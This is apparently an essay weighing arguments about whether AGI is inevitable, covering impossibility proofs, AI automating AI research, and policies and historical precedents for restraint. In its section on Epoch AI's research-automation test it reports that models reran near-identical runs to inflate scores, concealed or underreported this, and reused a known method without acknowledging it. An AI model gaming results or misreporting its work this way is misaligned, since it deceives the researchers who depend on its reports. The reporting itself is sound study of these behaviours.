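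But the lack of a guarantee does not make something impossible. The atmosphere is also a complex system, yet meteorologists can usefully forecast it for about a week with models they know to be incomplete. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models of complex systems exist, including language models. To rule out AGI, they would have to show that no partial model could be good enough. AGI only has to match people, who are also bad at predicting wars, markets and what their friends will say next.

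Landgrebe and Smith respond better to two theoretical arguments for AGI. The first uses a theorem showing that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. If intelligence is a function from what people perceive to what they do, then some network could reproduce it. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorem doesn't show that training would find this network, and that it covers only a fixed function over a bounded range of inputs. The second is Chalmers's argument from brain simulation, supported by the principle that a computer can simulate any finite physical system. They reply that this principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody could obtain.

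This last answer makes their conclusion weaker than it sounds. They say they do not consider the brain's dynamics uncomputable once known, so "mathematically impossible" means something closer to "impossible for anyone to find out how to do", which is a prediction about what engineers will be able to do. They add that even a perfect simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment. That is true, but a living brain can't predict one either, and a simulated person as capable as a living one would be AGI by most definitions.

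Landgrebe and Smith's own description of the brain also weakens their argument. They write that it can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. They are materialists, so they believe a physical mechanism does this. Nobody gave that mechanism a complete model of the world, and evolution, as Chalmers noted, had no foresight. Coping with new situations therefore can't require a complete model, and engineers may not need one either. GPT-3 learned to translate even though the people who trained it had no equations for translation. To rule out AGI, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no computer could do even approximately what the brain's mechanism does, and the lack of equations for the brain doesn't show that.

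Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies report scores. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the best systems scored near 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which suggests that the answers were in their training data. Leaked answers inflate a score, while tests that reject correct work lower it. Leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, which uses private code, when it appeared, though Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder.

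Landgrebe and Smith make a similar complaint about Chatbot Arena, where members of the public choose between two anonymous answers. Some companies privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best result. Once a score becomes a target, developers learn to raise it without necessarily improving the ability it is meant to measure. Landgrebe and Smith admit that this weakens the case that machines are becoming generally intelligent but doesn't show that machines can't become so. Even a score of 23% on code that the models could not have seen is evidence of some ability to handle new material.

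They make one checkable prediction, which is that tests built from constantly renewed, unseen material will show that machines can't cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training. They cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study by researchers at Apple, as early confirmation. In that study, reasoning models failed at puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles became large enough. But a tower of n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. A model will run out of space if it has to write out every move, but not if it can write and run a short program. The models therefore failed at least partly because they had to record so many moves, and a person without paper would do worse.

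### Whether learning human behaviour is feasible

Van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, present their objection as a theorem. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as the work requires and faces none of the usual practical obstacles. Each example pairs a situation, such as a conversation so far, with something a person did in it, such as the next remark. Dr Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than a set limit K, that responds appropriately to a situation s with a probability of at least

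|B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours appropriate in s, and n is the length of the situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². The program therefore only needs to do slightly better than random guessing. If 5 out of 100 possible replies are appropriate, a random guess succeeds 5% of the time. With n = 10 and a margin of 1/n², the program needs to succeed 6% of the time.

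The theorem is that this problem is intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows faster than any power of n. Trying every program would take too long, because there are 2^K programs of K bits, and when K is 300 that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no cleverer method would be fast enough either.

Their proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast solution to one problem would also give a fast solution to another that is known to be hard. The hard problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone has a source of examples, each a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most k symbols predicts every label correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. The reduction works like this:

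1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Give it examples from the Perfect-vs-Chance source, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples.
4. If the program is right clearly more than half the time, a short predictive program exists. If repeated attempts never produce one, none exists.

A fast learner would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues use a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara to show that this problem is NP-hard, which places it in a large family of problems with no known fast solution. If no fast algorithm can solve such problems, even using random choices, then Dr Ingenia's method can't exist. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, is unproven, but most complexity theorists believe it. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the near future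 will be "at best decoys" for human cognition.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) objects to what the proof by van Rooij and colleagues assumes about data, not to its complexity assumption. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with examples of human behaviour, but their proof allows examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. That includes sources designed to defeat learning, such as labels produced by a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that the output looks random. A method could learn human conversation very well and still fail completely on these labels. The proof rules out a method that can learn from every such source, but AGI does not require one.

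Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the same proof to ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which AlexNet succeeded. If photographs replace situations and labels replace behaviours, the proof implies that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, and that even learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is. Those tasks are feasible because pictures have a great deal of structure, and some learning methods suit that structure. Researchers call a method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others its inductive bias. Human behaviour has structure too. Chess players obey the rules of chess, and people's sentences mostly follow grammar.

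A defender could reply that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour must include the unlearnable cases. Guerzhoy answers that if the data include the intermediate steps, or computer code for the same algorithm, learning may become much easier. If someone leaves out the essential information on purpose, the problem is no longer interesting. Nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, and we don't consider people unintelligent for that.

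He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Their low bar creates another problem, though. A chatbot's replies to ordinary messages are appropriate far more often than random strings of words would be, so current models already do what the theorem is supposed to show is infeasible, at least in conversations of ordinary length. Intractability concerns how fast the difficulty grows as conversations get longer, so the models could still fail at some greater length. The theorem doesn't give that length, which may be more than a person could handle.

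Van Rooij and Guest have kept to their view, warning psychologists in a 2026 Radboud University news release that research on AI models will never be an adequate substitute for understanding human thought. That warning may be right even if AGI arrives, because a machine could match what people achieve without working as people do or explaining how people think.

### What current systems lack

Most critics of scaling think AGI is possible but needs something more than scale. Sutton is one of them, although believers in scaling often quote his essay. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models learn to imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions. Two months later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that models generalise much worse than people and that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research.

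*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) divides the gap between current systems and general intelligence into three parts. Kriuk accepts that scale has achieved coverage, which means handling a wide variety of tasks. But he thinks it has only partly given systems the ability to adapt without human help, since people still choose the prompts, training settings and data, and has contributed almost nothing to a system's ability to change its own structure. A large language model remains a language model even when a problem would suit a decision tree, which is a simple sequence of yes-or-no tests. However, a person can also solve such a problem without changing their own structure, by using software to build a decision tree, and a language model with access to a computer can do the same.

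The lack of continual learning is harder to dismiss. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can use the text in front of it and consult notes it saved earlier, but it doesn't improve at a job over a year the way an employee would. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to measure whether models learn from experience. Early results suggested that they struggle to do so.

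The evidence on learning from few examples is more mixed. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while a thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, so people need thousands of times less language than the model did. Once trained, though, models can often learn a new task from a few examples, as GPT-3 did. They have also become much better at solving unfamiliar problems, which critics in 2024 and 2025 considered a basic weakness. The best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% in March 2026 to over 70% by November.

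Reliability in ordinary work has improved less than those scores might suggest. A system that solves a strange puzzle can still miss something a new colleague would have learned in the first month. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. The tasks come from one small research group, but they are the kind of work users would expect these models to do well.

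Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* that a single model will fall short of general intelligence but a team of specialist models will not. They say a single model's parameters have to be a compromise between tasks, while specialists learn much faster. In their analysis, a single model's error falls in proportion to N^(−1/D), where N is the number of examples and D is the number of dimensions in the whole problem. A specialist's error depends on the smaller number of dimensions in its own task. Halving the error takes 2^100 times as much data with 100 dimensions, but 1,024 times as much with 10.

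The comparison is unfair because it assumes that the team always sends each task to the right specialist, while the single model has no information about how the tasks are structured. Real networks do exploit structure, since otherwise learning to recognise photographs with thousands of pixels would take more data than anyone could collect. Even if Liao and colleagues are right, their argument counts against one way of building AGI and supports another, which companies are already pursuing.

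### Whether AI can invent what is missing

Even if scaling current methods never produces continual learning, it could still lead to AGI by producing systems good enough at AI research to invent continual learning. To complete their argument, sceptics who say that scaling alone fails therefore also need to argue that neither scaled-up systems nor people will find the missing ingredients.

Researchers are looking for ways to provide the continual learning that critics say is missing. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces a training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In ordinary reinforcement learning on code, a model writes a program and receives a single score, which doesn't show which part of the program was wrong. But a failed program usually produces an error message. In SDPO, the model reassesses each token of its attempt with the error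 message available, and is then trained to make the improved choices without seeing the message. *Test-Time Self-Distillation* applies the same idea while a model is working on a problem, so that it can keep learning from its failures after they no longer fit in the text it can process at once. This is a limited form of continual learning.

Epoch AI used SDPO to test whether AI could make such an invention itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of time on GPUs, the chips that developers use for training. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. They had to invent a new training method that beat a strong existing one, and do all the work themselves, from thinking of ideas to running the experiments and interpreting the results. Epoch AI then compared their improvement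 with SDPO's.

Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time. Even that small gain seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen's full report of the same title (2026), which is effectively no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If the scores of ten identical runs vary randomly around 50, with a standard deviation of 1, the best will typically be about 51.5, even though nothing has improved. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its repeats. Anyone using these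 models for research would have to check everything they reported, which removes much of the benefit.

Newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though they probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. This suggests that the models struggled both to come up with ideas and to make a known idea work.

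The result comes from a single test built around one invention, SDPO, which Epoch AI chose after it had already succeeded. Researchers rarely publish failed ideas, so an ordinary human team with the same budget might not have matched SDPO either. The result is good evidence that these models could not reliably produce an important new training method in the autumn of 2026, but much weaker evidence about what their successors will do.

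The models do far better when the goal is clear and they can measure progress quickly. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, tested 18 models, also without internet access, on training a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726 after nearly nine days, closing 81.7% of the gap. Sol closed 35.9%. The best models measured the random variation between runs, retested ideas that had failed under earlier recipes and removed changes that had stopped helping. But none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

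The LessWrong forum post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports a similar improvement on a small image-recognition task. Fable 5 beat the best known training time, while older models had made mostly marginal changes. Together with Epoch AI's test, these results suggest that current models are good at combining and tuning known techniques but much worse at finding new ones. It is hard to say how much that matters, since many published advances in AI also combine known techniques.

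People at the companies still make many of the important decisions. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute describes some projects in which AI systems propose and test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research, sceptics should revise the assumptions behind forecasts of a distant AGI.

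### What each objection would rule out

If Landgrebe and Smith are right, no machine will ever be AGI, whatever method its builders use. Conditional and strict inevitability would both be false, and it would be pointless to ask whether anyone would notice AGI's arrival.

A sound version of van Rooij and colleagues' theorem would show that companies could not obtain human-like behaviour by training on examples of it, however much they spent. This is narrower than their own conclusion, which covers human-level cognition in general. The result would seriously weaken the scaling hypothesis, but it would not rule out simulating a brain or building machines that match people's results by other means. AlphaZero, for example, became better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

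A missing ingredient only delays AGI until somebody finds it. The delay could be long, as it was for deep learning. Researchers knew how to train networks with several layers by the mid-1980s, but the field took off only in 2012, once they had enough data and computing power to make the method work well. The delay could also be short, since GPT-3 came only three years after the transformer. Either delay is compatible with conditional inevitability, provided that the ingredient exists and people keep looking for it. But a forecast of AGI by 2030 depends heavily on how long the delay is.

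## The argument that societies can choose not to build AGI

People will find what AGI still lacks only if they keep looking for it, and several writers argue that societies could decide to stop. In the Guardian essay *Human-level AI is not inevitable*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) responds to a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that technology happens because it is possible. Lovely argues that it happens because people make it happen. He points out that the computing power to train GPT-2 existed more than a decade before OpenAI used it, but nobody knew the attempt would be worthwhile. Barnett and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from GPT-4, which came soon after the computing power for it existed. They and Lovely can both be right, because no company in 2008 believed in scale and could pay for it, but one did by 2020.

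Lovely concedes that nobody can rule out AGI over many millennia, but he disputes the claim that it is imminent and resistance is futile. He thinks it matters a great deal whether AGI comes in five years or in a hundred. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had earlier criticized a related mistake in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She argues that people treat any nonzero pressure as overwhelming, so they count a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all. She also doubts that economic pressure is as strong as they assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year and no government was holding penicillin back.

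AI is no longer neglected in that way, so anyone who wants a delay now has to bring it about on purpose. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a way to do this in *Keep the Future Human*. In his closing chapter, *The choice before us*, he calls the inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate". He defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. He wants governments to forbid that combination and encourage "Tool AI", which can be very powerful as long as it doesn't have all three.

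### Counting and capping chips

Officials can judge whether a company is able to carry out a large training run by counting its chips. Suppose a run takes 10^26 arithmetic operations. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a single chip would need about 8,000 years. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. Running and cooling them would take roughly 40 megawatts, as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes use. Few companies could supply the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features.

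Aguirre would require developers to report the computing power they use, and would set hard caps on the amount used to train and run models. The cap on running models matters because a company can also get better results by letting a finished model reason for longer or by having thousands of copies work together. Security features in the chips, like those in phones, could help enforce both caps. Lovely suggests that governments could make cloud providers halt training runs that break the rules, with a threshold high enough to affect only developers who can spend more than $100 million on one run.

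If AGI could emerge without a dedicated project, capping the size of training runs has an advantage over banning projects that aim at AGI. A ban would not cover a company that only wanted a better customer-service agent, while a cap would apply to that company's large training runs whatever their purpose.

The main weakness of a fixed cap is that methods improve. If researchers halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after five years a training run at the cap can achieve what would have taken 32 times as much computing power at the start. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap until it covered computers that universities and film studios own, or restrict research into better methods, which is much harder to observe than a data centre. A cap can therefore delay AGI more reliably than it can prevent it permanently.

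### Six attempts at restraint

Evidence on whether people can hold back a technology they know, or nearly know, how to build has to come from history. Past cases differ in what people gave up and in whether they had an alternative.

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, which combined genes from different organisms, because a modified bacterium might spread disease. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety precautions in February 1975. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued formal guidelines. The moratorium and the rules that followed delayed some experiments and required some expensive laboratories. Diabetics could keep using insulin from pigs and cattle until human insulin made by bacteria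 reached the market in 1982. This is a good precedent for a pause, but the biologists were a small profession with one main funder, and they paused so that the work could continue safely.

Dozens of countries have banned human reproductive cloning since Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned person. Grace finds this striking because countries held back without much explicit coordination, even though she thinks cloning would make them more competitive. But countries had little reason to clone people. Infertile couples had other treatments, and a government that cloned its best physicist would wait 25 years to find out whether the clone took up physics. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and cloning people was likely to produce many miscarriages and sick children. Countries gave up little by banning cloning, so the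 bans are weak evidence about whether a country would give up something it badly wanted.

**Germline editing.** Editing an embryo's genes, which makes changes the resulting person can pass on, became much easier after researchers developed the CRISPR tool in 2012, but most scientists held back. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease usually have an alternative, because clinics can screen their embryos and implant one without it. Forgoing editing mainly harms the few couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. The punishment seems to have deterred imitators for years, but it came after the births. A rule that fails to prevent one violation is still useful in medicine, but it might be useless against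 AGI, since a developer could copy the first system as soon as it existed.

Italy closed its last nuclear reactors in 1990, and Germany closed its last in 2023. In the United States, construction nearly stopped for decades after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, though high building costs may have contributed as much as fear. France and China kept building. Countries that gave up reactors could burn coal and gas instead, which caused more air pollution and carbon emissions. Public fear was thus enough to make rich democracies turn down a useful technology for a generation or more, but not to stop it worldwide, as preventing AGI would require.

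Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of this argument because nothing else matches their destructive power. The United States built the first bomb partly because it wrongly believed that Germany was ahead. Lovely quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who questions when, or even whether, anyone would have built one if the Americans had not done so during the war. It is difficult to accept that nobody would have, because physicists in several countries understood fission by 1939. Lovely's evidence about what happened afterwards is stronger. Analysts in the 1960s expected almost every country that could build the bomb to do so, but governments abandoned most of the roughly three dozen programmes they began. The number of warheads is now less than a fifth of its 1986 peak.

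This restraint has lasted more than half a century since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and it has required inspections, sanctions and sometimes the threat of war. Countries had no technical substitute for a bomb, but many had a political one, such as the American protection that West Germany and Japan could rely on. Nobody stopped the first country from building a bomb, and the treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep theirs, so it is a precedent for stopping the spread of a technology after someone has built it.

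**Encryption.** During the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption software as a munition and generally limited exported products to 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher broke such a key in about eight days using idle computers. The limits weakened foreign customers' security and lost American companies sales, and people who wanted to shop safely online had no substitute for strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for three years without charging him, and supporters legally exported PGP's code by printing it as a book. The government dropped most of the limits in 2000.

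Bombs have been easier to control than encryption largely because of the materials they require. Every nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and possible to trace, while anyone with a copy of PGP could make another for free. AI resembles bombs in that training a leading model takes scarce equipment, but it resembles encryption in that the finished model is a file. If the developer publishes that file or a thief steals it, a government trying to recall it would face the same problem officials faced with PGP, so restraint has to come before training is complete. Even with the file, however, running a very large model takes many chips.

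### Whether AGI is too valuable to refuse

Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear weapons are the proper test, because many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. They consider reactors and clones the wrong test because neither offered a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides. They add that Catholic monarchs tried and failed to contain the printing press through licensing and censorship, and that Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery didn't stop smugglers from taking the designs abroad.

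If the reply is right, recombinant DNA, cloning and germline editing are poor guides to AGI, since a company could profit from an automated worker within weeks. The examples are less convincing as evidence that nobody can prevent an invention, because they show failures to contain technologies that already existed. The British were trying to keep their machines from reaching competitors, and the monarchs were trying to control the printing press. Successful preventions are harder to list, because a machine that people decided never to build leaves few records.

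Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, objects in *Technocalvinism* that Barnett and colleagues begin by claiming that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are in place, but end by claiming this only of technologies that bring a decisive advantage. He considers the narrower claim unfalsifiable, because whether people developed a technology determines whether it counts as decisive. He also thinks people overlook useful inventions even when nobody forbids them. He doubts that a lack of draught animals explains why Mesoamericans had no carts, because people can push wheelbarrows, and the Inca loaded cargo onto llamas' backs instead of hitching them to carts.

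The charge of unfalsifiability is fair if "decisive" is defined only after the fact. Barnett and colleagues could answer it by stating in advance how large an advantage must be, and how soon it must come, to count as decisive. Nuclear weapons would then qualify by almost any measure, and the evidence would be mixed, because nine countries have them and many others that could build them have chosen not to.

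Drago's best example is renewable energy. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, but governments and investors who worried about their effects paid to develop one before it could compete, and solar and wind power are now often cheaper. The example supports Barnett and colleagues' claim that a substitute makes restraint easier, but contradicts their account of where substitutes come from, since people can decide to create one. Drago wants researchers to do the same for AI by building systems that make workers more productive without replacing them. He thinks talented researchers are scarce enough for their choices to matter, and mentions that Meta reportedly offered one more than a billion dollars.

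It is uncertain whether such tools could compete with AGI. Solar panels replaced coal plants because customers get the same electricity from either. But an employer who buys a tool still has to pay the worker who uses it, and AGI would remove that cost. Drago warns that the opportunity may close, because people who have lost their jobs to automation have less money to spend on tools that would have kept them employed. A government could make the tools more competitive with taxes or with Aguirre's stricter liability for harm from autonomous general systems, but it would have to do so while rival countries imposed no such measures on their own companies.

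Drago also accuses Barnett and colleagues of inconsistency, because people who think automation is inevitable shouldn't need to recruit engineers to bring it about. This is his weakest point. Someone can believe automation is inevitable and still want it to arrive sooner, or want to profit from it. Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want to hasten automation.

*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by someone who broadly accepts technological determinism, takes a position between the two. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that must reach the valley floor. The reply points out that a lot of water is in lakes, clouds and glaciers, and that some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. It argues that delay is possible but harmful, and gives the example of self-driving cars, which could save millions of lives but which unions may try to stop. Grace's list of restrained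 technologies includes a similar case. According to Grace, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban prevented researchers from finding out whether a vaccine would work.

### How belief in inevitability feeds the race

Barnett and colleagues treat competition as a fact everyone has to adapt to. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that competition depends partly on what the competitors believe. They think a confident prediction of AGI needs three premises: non-biological intelligence must be possible and recognisable, past patterns must hold over the long term, and technological progress must stay exponential. The strongest version of the prediction requires certainty about all three. Someone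 who is 80% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 51% sure that all three are true.

States and companies that believe AGI is inevitable still have a strong reason to build it first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The Manhattan Project is a partial precedent, since the mistaken belief that Germany was ahead helped lead to the atomic bomb.

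A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a country loses 1 unit by joining the race and 20 by falling behind a rival with AGI. Joining is worthwhile if the country thinks its rival has more than a 5% chance of succeeding. If both countries put the chance at 2%, neither joins and AGI stays far away, which seems to confirm that they were right. If both put it at 50%, both join, and they may build AGI within a few years with the same technology. But the race can produce AGI only if AGI is possible, which Landgrebe and Smith deny.

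The model also shows a limit to Fisher and Severini's hope that a better appreciation of the uncertainty will give governments room to decide. A government doesn't have to think AGI is inevitable in order to race, because with these numbers a 6% chance is enough. Changing beliefs about feasibility would calm the race only if both governments came to believe that AGI is very unlikely, and recent progress makes that harder to believe every month. It may be easier to change what they believe about each other, or about what the winner would get.

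### Restraint by one company

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI progress. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic then tried a limited slowdown on its own. Its chief executive, Amodei, called for slower progress in September. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out some voluntary measures but still described a full stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

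One measure was to delay pretraining the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and no incident prompted it. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the abilities of future ones, and Amodei proposes a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

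The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put these measures into its model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. Lifland (2026) reports the group's results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

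| Measure | Median delay according to Lifland | Delay to superintelligence according to Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

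A six-week pause delays progress by only a few days because it stops only one training run. Anthropic's researchers can continue other experiments, and what they learn will go into the postponed model. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies repeatedly and slows the process by which each model helps build the next. But it doesn't stop research either, because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep using the best model already available to them, which is only slightly behind.

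These figures depend heavily on the model. Lifland thinks that 2 to 3 days is a slight underestimate, and the estimates for the waiting periods have wide ranges. The forecasters also expect AI to take over AI research soon. If it doesn't, a waiting period would have much less of a feedback loop to slow. Still, nobody has given a good reason to think that a six-week delay at one company would postpone AGI by more than about six weeks, and its competitors are free to use the time.

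Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and that Anthropic has offered to slow to 85. The comparison is about right as a measure of how much the delay changes the date of AGI. Still, Anthropic judged that it could delay by six weeks, which counts against the idea that competition leaves companies no choice. The amount a company can slow down on its own seems small, and it shrinks as competitors get closer.

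### Restraint by one country

A government can bind all the companies in its territory at once. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would do this in the United States. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could be dissolved.

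Despite its name, the bill would prohibit AGI. The summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Newspapers described the definition more narrowly. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story (Cappelletti, 2026), describes the first part as AI that exceeds human ability.

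The bill's broad definition is also a weakness. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Anyone who accepts Agüera y Arcas's view that AGI arrived with the first large language models would have to agree. A court would face the same disagreements about definitions as researchers, but with prison sentences at stake. A limit on computing power would be easier to apply, though it would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

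The bill has not become law. Cappelletti reported in September that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight of AI. The bill's supporters included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Lovely says that in the few polls on superhuman AI, large majorities of Americans opposed it. The proposal shows that elected politicians will consider a ban, but not that a ban would last once it led to losses of jobs, investment or military advantage.

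An American ban could still have a large effect, because the leading closed-model laboratories are American and much of the chip supply depends on American designs or on allies who cooperate with American export controls. But Moonshot would be only months behind the point where the Americans had stopped, and American law would not require it to stop. The sponsors seem to recognise this, because the bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

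### Restraint by every country that could build it

Some leaders of AI companies say they would slow down if others did. A 2026 press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries also slowed. These promises are easy to make before anyone tests them. If they are sincere, the race is easier to stop than one in which each side builds whatever its rival builds.

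Suppose that two countries each get 4 points if both hold back from building AGI and 2 if both race to build it. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A country that believes its rival will hold back with probability q can expect 4q points from holding back and 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, from racing. Holding back is better when q is above two-thirds. Inspections that raised each side's confidence that the other will hold back from 50% to 70% would switch the best choice for both from racing to holding back.

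Now suppose a country racing alone gets 5 points, because AGI lets it dominate its rival. The expected value of racing rises to 2 + 3q, which is higher than 4q at every level of confidence. Inspections would no longer be enough. The countries would also need penalties for cheating, or a share in the benefits of whatever AI the agreement allowed.

Much of the dispute over whether societies can refuse AGI is about which of these games governments think they are playing. Aguirre argues that AGI would absorb power rather than grant it to its builder, so a lone winner would gain much less than it expected. Grace similarly argues that nobody has an economic reason to build a machine that would probably destroy its owner. Amodei thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, which makes sense only if the winner can control what it has built. Leaders who are unsure whether they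 could control AGI may act as if they were playing the second game, because the gains from winning are easier to picture than the loss of control.

Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. The history of arms control gives more reason to believe that rivals can make such deals than that they will keep them. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no system of inspection, and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Large data centres are easier to find than laboratories that grow bacteria, but inspectors would also have to learn what the chips were being used for, and companies and armies have strong reasons to keep that secret.

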